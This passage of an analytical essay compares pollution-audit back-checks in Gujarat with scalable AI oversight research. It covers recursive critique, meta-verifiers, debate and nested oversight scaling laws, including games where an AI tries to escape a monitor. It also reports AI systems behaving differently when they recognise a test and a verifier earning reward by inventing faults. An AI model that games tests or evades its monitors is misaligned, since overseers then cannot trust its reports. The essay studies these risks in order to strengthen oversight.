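Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some readings in the control group too. The researchers hadn't warned the auditors about this, and they didn't pass the results to the board or use them to set pay. The comparison therefore shows how auditors behaved when they had no reason to expect a back-check.

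### The same auditors, honest in one place and not in another

In the control group, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles in chimney smoke. The colleges found that 59 per cent of plants exceeded it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious.

| Particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors | Colleges |
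|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Treatment plants | 39% | 14% |

The colleges also found more very low readings than the auditors did. A corrupt auditor has no obvious reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors found it cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure properly. If so, the old system led auditors to skip proper measurement as well as to favour their clients.

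Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of control-group readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 in 100.

Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a treatment plant than at a control plant. Better auditors joining the new scheme therefore can't explain the whole result. When the researchers compare each firm's readings directly with the back-checks, however, the sample is much smaller and the difference within firms is no longer statistically significant.

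Whether Gujarat's auditors behaved well or badly depended mostly on who had hired them and whether anyone would repeat their work. For an organisation that can't tell in advance who is honest, this is more encouraging than Hurwicz's hope that institutions could find guardians whose ethics ruled out corruption.

Factories in the treatment group also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the control group about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports this as a 28 per cent fall. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few control plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings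 nearly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were real.

The dirtiest plants stood to lose the most from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for plants less than 50 per cent over the limit.

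In an overlapping experiment, the researchers sent recently retired board staff to inspect some plants more often, raising the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections a year. The board issued more than twice as many citations to these plants, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution did not fall significantly. Doubling the number of inspections didn't guarantee a large improvement, though the estimates from the two experiments are too imprecise to prove that honest audits work better than frequent inspections.

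### What it cost

The companion report estimates that proper audits cost an extra $400 per plant per year, and that back-checking a fifth of them cost another $180. The back-checks added about a fifth to the audit fee, so qc in the last section's cost series is about 0.2. At that rate, audits plus an endless chain of back-checks on the same terms would cost only about 1.25 times as much as the audits alone.

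Duflo and colleagues estimate a total cost of about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own costs, against $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They call these figures far from definitive. They valued cleaner air and water using pollution charges in China and Colombia because they couldn't find suitable estimates for India.

### Nobody back-checked the colleges

The colleges were a sensible choice for the layer above the auditors. They were certified to audit a different class of plants, so they never competed for these audits and had no clients among these factories to please. But neither the article nor the companion report describes anyone repeating the colleges' measurements. The researchers also had no data on how accurate the colleges were in their own audits, but speculated that the colleges, as large and mostly non-profit institutions, would care more about their reputations.

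The colleges also took most of the samples in the final pollution survey, so both main findings, that auditors became more honest and that factories became cleaner, depend on the colleges' competence and good faith. Their readings at control plants are reassuring because they spread widely on both sides of the limit and included many violations. If treatment plants had bribed the colleges, though, the readings there would have fallen just as they would after a real clean-up. Bribery seems unlikely because the survey took place six months after the last audit, when a plant had less to gain from a clean reading, but the design doesn't rule it out.

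Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors. The companion report adds that rarer back-checks would make collusion easier, because an auditor would have fewer people to bribe and each remaining reading would count for more. This is a practical objection to saving money by checking less and punishing more, a strategy that follows from the deterrence condition.

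The research team was the top layer, above the colleges. It hired the colleges, assigned the auditors and raised the money. One of its principal investigators, Hardik Shah, was also an administrator at the pollution board. His position there helped the researchers work with the board and later persuade it to adopt the reform, but it also meant the team wasn't fully independent of the regulator.

### A package that is hard to take apart

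The researchers introduced the lottery, the central pool and the back-checks together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. They also expected the parts to depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. Back-checks alone would be a weak incentive if plants could keep choosing auditors known for leniency.

Two findings suggest what individual parts of the treatment did. Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay for auditors began. Nothing similar happened in the control group, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing, so something else might have changed that month. Auditors also reported more accurately at control plants after a surprise back-check there, perhaps because they realised it could happen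 again.

The experiment lasted only two years. That is enough time to see whether auditors respond to new incentives, but auditors, factories and colleges might need longer to find a way around them.

Advance notice may explain some of the difference between the audits and the back-checks. Auditors arranged their visits ahead of time, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. An honest auditor would then record a low reading that an unannounced back-check would contradict. But this can't easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit.

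### Roads, town halls and telephone calls

Three other studies help show which parts of the Gujarat result are likely to hold elsewhere. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4 per cent, but some villages learned before construction began that their project would certainly be audited. Olken then had engineers dig samples from the finished roads and estimate what the roads should have cost. The audits reduced missing spending from roughly 28 to 19 per cent.

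Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the spending was unaccounted for. The government's auditors mostly found breaches of procedure rather than proof of theft, so a village official could expect an audit and still doubt that it would lead to punishment. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project jobs to relatives, which was harder for an auditor to object to. Olken's engineers measured theft independently of the official auditors. They played much the same role as the colleges in Gujarat, and readers have to trust them in the same way.

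Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities for audits by public lottery in 2003, with journalists and political parties invited to watch the draw. This addresses the worry that whoever draws the sample will leave out the worst cases. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities that had already been audited with others being audited for the first time. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. Using a model, they attribute most of the reduction to fear of legal and other consequences outside elections.

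But their measure of corruption comes from the federal auditors' own reports. A mayor who had become more honest and one who had become better at hiding corruption could look the same in those reports. The lottery makes the choice of municipality random, but the measurement still depends on the auditors who visit.

Both studies mainly tested whether audits change the behaviour of the people being audited. The call-centre experiment in *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) is closer to the situation of a rater who might skip the work. Employees asked for donations by telephone and earned more when they reported more pledges, which gave them a reason to invent some. The company called back a sample of the supposed donors to check. The researchers varied how much monitoring employees experienced, and neither the employees nor their direct managers knew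 about the experiment.

Many employees cheated more when monitoring seemed looser, as the deterrence condition predicts, but a substantial proportion didn't respond at all. Those who cheated more tended to think the company treated its staff badly. An employer who pays staff less and treats them worse may therefore need to spend more on checks.

Some of the unresponsive employees may have the ethics that Hurwicz wanted in a guardian, which makes them possible candidates for the top layer. An organisation could look for them by quietly reducing the monitoring that staff can see while still measuring their work in secret. It would then have to trust the people doing the secret measuring. A large bribe is also a much stronger temptation than a small bonus for a false pledge, so I would not assume that someone who resisted the bonus would also refuse the bribe.

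### Gujarat kept the lottery and dropped the back-checks

The pollution board approved the reform in 2012, but it needed the High Court's permission and did not put the reform into practice until 2015. Software now assigns auditors to factories at random across the state, and the factories pay a fixed fee. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which funded the experiment, the board had not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019. Its own officials were reviewing the auditors' paperwork instead.

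Gujarat left out the only part of the package that gave the regulator an independent measurement. None of the officials gave a reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. A lottery stops a factory from choosing a lenient auditor, but the two can still make a deal after the draw, and the auditor can still invent readings to save the cost of sampling.

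In 2022 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), published a performance audit of Gujarat's efforts against air pollution. In the chapter *Other important issues*, it examined audit reports on 26 industrial plants, including power stations, refineries and cement works. Only six reports included an estimate of the total pollution released, and five of those estimates were wrong because the auditors hadn't converted the units of measurement. The board had not raised the missing figures with the auditors. Some readings in the reports also disagreed with the board's own inspections and with automatic monitors in the chimneys.

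CAG was in a sense auditing the auditors, but it reviewed documents and took no new samples, so its findings give little evidence of how many readings were false. Many of the plants were also much larger than those in the experiment. CAG doesn't name the auditors, but some of the plants may belong to the class that engineering colleges audit. If so, this was a rare outside look at the colleges' work. The reports were not public, so residents and independent researchers couldn't check them either.

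The board had little capacity to do more. Between 2007–08 and 2019–20, permits in force under the main pollution laws more than tripled, while the samples the board analysed rose by only a quarter. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the board's posts.

No other state had copied the Gujarat system by 2019, though Odisha and Andhra Pradesh had considered it. India's environment ministry issued national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* explains that the rules provide for certified auditors, a code of conduct and random assignment, but that the auditors' capacity and independence remain open questions. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. No one appears to have published a repeat of the original experiment, or a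 new comparison of auditors' readings with back-checks since Gujarat changed its system.

Some of the original researchers have also worked on a market for pollution permits in Surat, where automatic monitors send live readings from factory chimneys. Plants in the market cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with plants under ordinary regulation. Like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, the monitors still depend on whoever installs them.

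### From chimney smoke to AI answers

The medicines company could copy much of the Gujarat design. It could assign raters at random, pay them from a fund that the product team doesn't control, and have someone else repeat a random fifth of their work. Back-checking would be easier than in Gujarat because the second rater would see the same stored answer as the first, whereas a chimney's smoke changes in the ten days between readings.

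The lottery might work less well for outside audits of advanced AI systems. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if only three firms can examine a particular AI system, each will keep auditing the same few companies, and an auditor who hopes to work for one of them later still has a reason to be lenient.

Gujarat's auditors also knew how to measure pollution, and many did good work as consultants. The reform mainly gave them a reason to use skills they already had. A similar reform would do much less for a rater who lacks the knowledge to spot an error.

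Raters of AI answers also lack the agreed measurement that made it possible to pay auditors for accuracy. The auditors and the colleges used the same technology and standard procedures, so a consistent gap between their readings was good evidence that something was wrong. Two pharmacologists may both read an answer carefully and still disagree about whether it is misleading. A bonus for matching the second reader would encourage raters to guess that reader's opinion. Paying for accuracy is more promising for narrow questions with checkable answers, such as whether the system stated the correct maximum dose.

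Some AI systems behave differently when they recognise a test, just as a factory might clean up before a scheduled visit. The auditor may report the test accurately and still give a false picture of ordinary use. Unannounced checks of real use would help, provided the system can't recognise those too.

Honest reports must also reach someone who can act on them, for example by delaying an AI system's release. Gujarat's worst polluters had reason to believe the board might cut off their electricity.

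The reform reduced false reports but did not eliminate them. Five false readings in 100 may be tolerable in what Christiano calls a low-stakes situation, but not where a single error could be irreversible.

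## Experiments with critics of critics and chains of AI overseers

In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney as the first. With difficult AI work, there may be nobody available who can tell whether the work is right. Some researchers hope that judging a review is easier than judging the work itself. A person who could never find the mistake in a 20-page proof may still be able to tell whether a colleague is right that line 12 divides by zero. If the same is true at each level above, every layer has an easier task than the one below it.

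### People judging people's critiques

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this idea with 32 annotators, all with bachelor's degrees, and five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. The sets covered English and Chinese reading, school mathematics, civil-service reasoning and visual puzzles. At the lowest level, annotators answered the questions. To write a *critique*, an annotator read two people's answers and working, then gave their own answer. A *critique of critique* did the same with two critiques, and a third-order critique with two critiques of critiques. Annotators at each level could also read everything below it, and could reject both outputs they were comparing.

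In school mathematics, accuracy rose at every level. But a third-order critique takes much more work than an answer, so the table includes a comparison at equal effort.

| School mathematics | One person's accuracy | Majority vote, at the cost of one third-order critique |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Critique of critique | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| Third-order critique | 93.8% | 93.8% |

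Wen and colleagues count every answer and every critique as the same amount of work. A third-order critique rests on two answers, two critiques and two critiques of critiques, so it takes about as much work as seven answers. With the same effort, seven people could answer the question separately and vote. The vote alone gave about 70 per cent of the improvement that three levels of critique gave, and the rest amounts to five questions out of 64. The third-order critique beat a vote among three critiques of critiques by less than two questions.

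Voting did less well on the English test, where it raised accuracy from 49.1 to 57.0 per cent, while the third-order critique reached 67.2. On the civil-service questions, where the chain stopped at the second order, a vote among five answers reached 83.6 per cent and the critique of critique reached 85.9.

The second-order critics did more than follow the majority. In mathematics, they were right 90.6 per cent of the time, whereas always siding with the majority of the answers and critiques at the levels below would have made them right 81.3 per cent of the time. They also took no longer than people answering from scratch, about 15 minutes a question, and felt more confident.

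So the hope has some support when the people involved have similar ability and are all trying to be right. These people also made different mistakes, which helps a critic a lot. If two answers disagree, at least one is wrong, and the critic can look for the step where they diverge.

### Errors that look like agreement

In a second experiment, the same annotators judged AI models' work on harder mathematics and English questions, which the models answered better than the annotators did. The models were two sizes of Qwen2.5, which was released in 2024 and is now badly dated. Each model answered the questions, criticised its own answers and then criticised those critiques, and the annotators took over at different levels.

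| Accuracy of people judging | AI answers | AI critiques | AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In ten of the twelve cases, people were more accurate than the AI outputs they were judging, by up to 8.6 percentage points. That is useful, since on their own they would have done worse than the AI. But accuracy no longer rose steadily with each level of critique. In three of the four rows, people at the third level did worse than people at the second. The declines are only one, three and two questions out of 64, so they don't prove that the third level does harm, but they don't support adding it either.

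The choice of questions also made the task easier than it might be in practice. Wen and colleagues removed every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, although an overseer needs the most help with errors that a model makes every time. The model sometimes answered the remaining questions correctly, so a critic comparing two attempts had some chance of seeing a correct answer.

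A third experiment used AI models as critics at every level, on questions that the model answered correctly less than 70 per cent of the time. When both of the outputs under review were wrong, critics based on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, reached the correct answer in 13.6 per cent of cases at the first level, 4.8 per cent at the second and 2.7 per cent at the third. Critics based on a mid-sized Qwen2.5 model did so in between 1 and 2 per cent of cases at every level.

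When both outputs were right, the Gemma critics' accuracy rose from 64.3 per cent at the first level to 92.8 at the third. When one was right and one wrong, both models' critics chose correctly about half the time, no better than chance. The higher critics seem to have mostly accepted whatever the lower ones agreed on.

These rates allow a rough calculation for cases where both original answers are wrong. One Gemma critic finds the truth 13.6 per cent of the time. A second level raises this to about 16 per cent, and a third to about 17 or 18, whether the two critics at each level err independently or always err together. The chain now takes seven units of work instead of three and still passes on more than four-fifths of these errors.

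When both lower reviewers make the same error, the next reviewer therefore sees agreement and has less reason to recheck the work than if they had disagreed. The upper layers of such a chain are best at resolving disputes, so they may miss the most important errors if those errors never cause a dispute.

### Training critics to check critics

General-purpose models from 2024 are a weak test of the idea, because nobody had trained them to criticise critiques. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model trained to do this. The team first trained a generator to write mathematical proofs and a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. But the verifier could receive full reward in training by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. The team therefore added a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether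 the reported faults exist and justify the score.

The average quality score of the verifier's analyses then rose from 0.85 to 0.96. But the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them, so the improvement is partly circular in the sense used earlier. The meta-verifier learned to judge analyses from examples scored by mathematicians, so the chain of AI checkers ends with those mathematicians' judgment.

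In the last two rounds of training, AI checkers completely replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement. For each proof, the verifier produced several independent analyses. The meta-verifier examined the ones that reported faults, and if it confirmed none, the proof counted as correct. This arrangement removes false alarms well, but a fault that every analysis missed never reached the meta-verifier.

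Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, but they report no experiment that compares the two tasks. If they are right, the upper layer's job is easier partly because it only checks reported faults and does not look for missed ones. *Counsel* (2026), a collection of human verdicts on AI judges' criticisms of AI agents, has the same limit. It records whether the judge was right to flag each fault, but not which faults the judge missed.

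The best evidence that the DeepSeek chain works comes from mathematicians outside it, who marked the final system's proofs and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, and every proof of a fully solved problem passed all 64 checks. Blind spots shared between its proof writing and its checking must have been fairly rare on these problems. We know this only because competition proofs are short enough for an expert to mark.

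Separating writing and checking into different turns also helped. When the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in a single response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a proof passes only if eight separate checks all accept it. With a verifier trained on expert judgements, this rule beat GPT-5.5, a much stronger general model than those in Wen's experiments. As a hypothetical example, if each check caught 30 per cent of flawed proofs and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of sound ones, eight independent checks would catch 94 per cent of the flawed proofs but also reject about a third of the sound ones.

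Having one model check work repeatedly is easier than getting independent checks. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys AI "judges of judges" and lists shared biases among the remaining problems. In one system it covers, a single model takes turns as author, judge and judge of the judge.

### Reviewers who overrule correct decisions

So far, an extra layer could at worst waste money, but a reviewer with the power to change decisions can also spoil good ones. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave AI models 96 tasks with seven options each. The models had to rule out the options that broke a limit protecting one party, then choose the one that was best for everyone from the rest. A second AI reviewed each choice and could replace it.

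Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, each changed 85 of 96 correct decisions into worse ones. Ali then ran the same reviews through an *evidence gate*, an ordinary program that accepted a change only if the reviewer had correctly shown that the original choice broke the limit and the replacement did not. The gate preserved all 96 correct decisions, and when the original choice had broken the limit, the final choice was right just as often as without the gate.

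The gate blocks any improvement to a choice that is permissible but not the best. This did little harm on those 96 tasks, but in a second set, about funding public projects, it lowered the share of best choices in such cases by 51 percentage points with Qwen and 87.5 with Mistral. The gate also works only where a program can calculate whether the limit was broken. In this it resembles TrueBit's miners, who settle a dispute by computing one step. It would not help decide whether an answer about two medicines is misleading.

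Letting the reviewer keep the decision, replace it or refer it upward did not reliably solve the problem. Qwen kept all 48 correct decisions in this version, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit. Mistral replaced every correct decision. Neither model referred any case upward, which is a bad sign for a hierarchy that depends on lower layers to refer cases they can't judge well. Both models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026, and stronger reviewers should overrule fewer good decisions.

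*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) supports that expectation. A mid-range reviewer from a different model family raised accuracy by 12 percentage points without making any correct answers wrong. The weakest reviewer changed none of 100 answers and doubled the computing cost. However, a reviewer needn't be stronger than the system it reviews. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from weaker models improved stronger models' answers, though poor critiques reduced the benefit.

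The order of the layers matters too. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a three-tier hierarchy of AI agents, in roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, to judge safety questions in healthcare. Lower tiers passed difficult or risky cases up. The full hierarchy did about 3 per cent better than a single tier. Removing the bottom tier hurt performance more than removing either of the others, and putting stronger models there improved it. An organisation that puts its best people at the top may do better to put them at the bottom, since the top sees only the cases that lower layers pass up.

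### Nested oversight as a series of contests

The hierarchies above add layers of reviewers for a single system, whereas nested oversight uses each system that passes review to oversee a stronger one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often oversight would succeed at every step of such a chain.

They treat each step as a game between a guard and a stronger opponent that is trying to get past it. Players have Elo ratings, as in chess. A guard with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

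1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 per cent of the time, and a guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9 per cent of the time. Each model has one rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill as guard and as opponent in each game. Engels and colleagues assume that, within limits, skill rises linearly with general ability.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances at each step:

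P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Suppose the final system is 400 points above the first guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. In the first column of results below, a guard and an opponent of equal general ability are evenly matched. In the second, the guard has a 600-point advantage over such an opponent, so it would win 97 per cent of the time.

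| Number of steps | No advantage for the guard | 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 76% |
| 2 | 6% | 83% |
| 4 | 2% | 80% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 68% |

With no advantage, splitting the climb into two steps gives each guard an opponent only 200 points stronger, which it beats 24 per cent of the time. But both steps have to succeed, which happens only about 6 per cent of the time. With the 600-point advantage, each of the two steps succeeds 91 per cent of the time, and both succeed 83 per cent of the time. With four steps, each succeeds 95 per cent of the time, but all four succeed only about 80 per cent of the time. Beyond a certain point, narrowing the gap between neighbours no longer makes up for adding more steps that can fail.

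A chain of overseers can therefore extend an advantage that the overseer already has over systems at its own level, but it can't create that advantage. The argument about Wentworth's policemen and Mega-Godzilla was about which column applies.

To find out, Engels and colleagues played models against each other in four games. In one, a group tries to identify a hidden traitor by discussion. In another, a judge listens to a debate and picks the right answer. The third asks a guard to spot a deliberately planted fault in computer code, and the fourth is a simulated crisis in which a monitor tries to keep an AI system under control. Using the trends they measured, and the best number of steps for each game, they estimated the chance of success at a 400-point gap:

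| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Faults in code | 10.0% |
| Simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks. None of these figures is close to acceptable for a dangerous technology. For comparison, Engels and colleagues mention an American limit for nuclear reactors of one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

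The risk also comes back with each new generation of systems. In the example above, two steps and a 600-point advantage gave an 83 per cent chance of success. If a company had to repeat the process four times, and one failure meant permanent loss of control, its chance of keeping control would be about 47 per cent.

There are good reasons not to take the percentages literally. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from early 2025 or before. They misbehaved because a prompt told them to, and role-playing an escape is weak evidence of whether a system could carry one out. The researchers measured each step separately and multiplied the results, although in a real chain one guard's mistake may make the next guard's more likely. The calculation also treats a system that loses to its guard as fully trustworthy afterward, though losing once doesn't make it honest.

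The general pattern is more believable than the numbers. In the code game, the models' rating as opponents rose faster with general ability than their rating as guards, because stronger models more often produced a fault that worked, though they were no better at hiding it. In the other three games, guards gained more from general ability than their opponents did. *FormalJudge* (2026), which used the same dated Qwen2.5 family as Wen and colleagues, found that AI judges became less accurate at detecting deception as the agents they judged grew larger. As the agents grew, a method that relied on formal proof increased its lead over those judges.

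### Checking an answer one has already seen

In most of these chains, whoever checks a piece of work already knows what the layer below concluded. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects people. The title refers to the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. The study used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the models' age matters less here than elsewhere because the subject was how people behave when an AI knows more than they do.

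In the first study, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and the artificial language Lojban, then discussed them with an AI system. Their accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, still below the 75 per cent they would have scored by copying the AI's first answers. Half of them had first read arguments for both possible answers. This made no difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis those people were right more often than the others when the AI was wrong.

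The second study was much more thorough. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then did about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73 per cent with it and 74 per cent without. GPT-4's own answers were right 75 per cent of the time.

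After researching the AI's answer, people were more confident in it than before, even when it was wrong. Some of them stood to earn $15 for each correct answer, so they had good reason to be careful. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of the AI's argument. If a wrong answer contains nine true statements, a reader who verifies all nine will feel that they have checked the answer.

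Some of the extra confidence may not be bias, because the questions were hard and honest research can also mislead. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and averaged 73 per cent. Two of them got 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 who saw the AI's answers. The group was tiny and its members were not randomly assigned, so this is a hint at most. It does suggest an easy precaution, having reviewers record a verdict before they learn what the layer below decided.

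That precaution works only if the reviewer can't guess. Someone whose job is to confirm that an advanced AI system is safe probably expects it to be competent, and may know that the company hopes for approval. Recchia and colleagues think this could bias the reviewer before any oversight method is used. This is especially a problem for the top layer, because the reviewer there usually hears about a system after everybody else has approved it.

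They also doubt two earlier encouraging results. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues found that people working with an AI model beat both the model and people working alone. On the factual questions, people may have just answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That advantage shrinks as models learn what people know. In the games of Engels and colleagues, better judges did better at debate, but better debaters did not. The questions stayed equally hard, though, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers.

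### Debate with stronger models

Experiments in 2026 used more capable systems and produced more detailed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose a solution to a coding problem or logic puzzle. A critic, which was another copy of that model, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers used hidden tests and answers to determine which solutions were actually right. The strongest models in the study were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed.

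Adding a critic improved the judge's score in three of the five pairings, by 14 to 16 percentage points under the main instructions, compared with hearing only the proposer. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its statement as a claim to check. It had no effect in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling them apart and the judge did less checking of its own after hearing the critic.

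That last finding resembles two human overseers each leaving the work to the other. More rounds of argument made no difference either, and a single independent critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result fits the rest of the evidence, in which the first good extra check provides most of the benefit and later ones add little.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges. The people made 507 judgements on unfamiliar scientific topics, and the researchers designed the experiment so that about half the judges started with a false general belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consulting a single AI adviser, which argued for one side, did not help. So an opposing debater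 can partly counter confirmation bias, although 57.6 per cent is still not much better than guessing between two answers.

In one set-up, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that might be due to chance. A weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Groups of three to seven AI judges showed no significant improvement under any method of combining their views.

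When similar AI judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the majority's view more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident. In mixed panels, the pattern reversed. A company that uses the same model for every judge on a review panel may therefore lose its only correct vote.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI company has been documented using scalable oversight methods like these in production. Elasky and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to start check whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. A developer can run both checks on coding problems, where hidden tests supply the right answers. A question such as whether a research plan is safe has no hidden test, so somebody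 would have to decide which of the critic's objections were correct.

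## Tests of reviewers with planted errors

A tester who has no questions with known answers can make some by planting errors. Someone at the medicines company takes a correct answer, changes the maximum dose from 40 milligrams to 400, and puts it in the rater's queue. If the rater approves it, the company learns that the rater missed the error, without paying a better pharmacologist to re-read the file. The tester doesn't need the skill to find such an error, because they already know what they changed.

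An additional reviewer has to be roughly as good as the person they check, but someone who tests that person with planted errors can be much less skilled. Rahman's contract and TrueBit's forced errors use planted errors to give checkers a reason to look. Most organisations that plant errors also want to measure the share that a reviewer catches.

### What a catch rate can tell

Suppose the tester adds 300 faulty answers to the 10,000 that the rater reads in a year, and the rater catches 240 of them, or 80 per cent. Luck could easily move that figure by four or five percentage points, but not by 20. If the rater also found 40 real errors, and real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, those 40 should be about 80 per cent of the total, so there were about 50 real errors and the rater missed about 10. Software engineers call this method *error seeding*. It requires 3 per cent more reading,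 plus the work of making the errors.

The estimate of how many errors a rater missed depends on the planted errors resembling the real ones. If the 40 real errors the rater caught were only 40 per cent of the total, there were 100 and 60 got through, but the rater's results on the planted errors would be the same.

A rater who rejects every answer would catch all 300, so the tester also needs to know how often the rater rejects sound answers. Sound answers are harder to supply than faulty ones, because a tester can be sure of having planted an error but much less sure that an answer has none.

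### The people behind the test

Whoever makes the test items has to choose errors that matter and keep them secret. Airports in the United Kingdom test cabin-bag screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images, and a contractor creates and manages the pictures. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company has supported the scheme for over 20 years. An employee who leaked the pictures could help screeners pass without making them better at finding weapons.

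The items then have to reach the reviewer at random and without warning. Scoring is easy if the reviewer only presses a button, but with a written review, someone has to decide whether it identified the planted error or criticized something near it. Finally, a manager has to act on the score, even if that means taking half the raters off the job just before a launch. A manager who wants to avoid this can ask for easier errors so that nearly everyone passes.

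These jobs mostly take less skill than another layer of review, and other people can check much of the work. For example, someone who could not have found the wrong dose can still see in the log that the tester changed 40 to 400.

### Gold questions for raters

Companies that supply human judgements for training AI often arrange their workers in tiers much like those of the medicines company. They also mix in *gold questions*, which are planted items with agreed answers.

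*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers labelled the test items themselves and selected applicants partly by how well they matched those labels, so the top layer of oversight was the researchers' own opinion. The contractors they hired agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time on which of two answers was better. Many careful raters would therefore fail a gold question that treated one of the two as correct.

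Gold questions are also weak protection against raters who pass their work to an AI tool. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked online workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of them used a language model. The study had only 44 workers and the tools have changed a lot since, but the incentive to use them has grown. A rater who pastes everything into a good model may pass the gold questions more easily than an honest colleague. The company would then be paying for a human check but getting a model's judgement, perhaps from the same model it wanted checked.

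### False weapons in real bags

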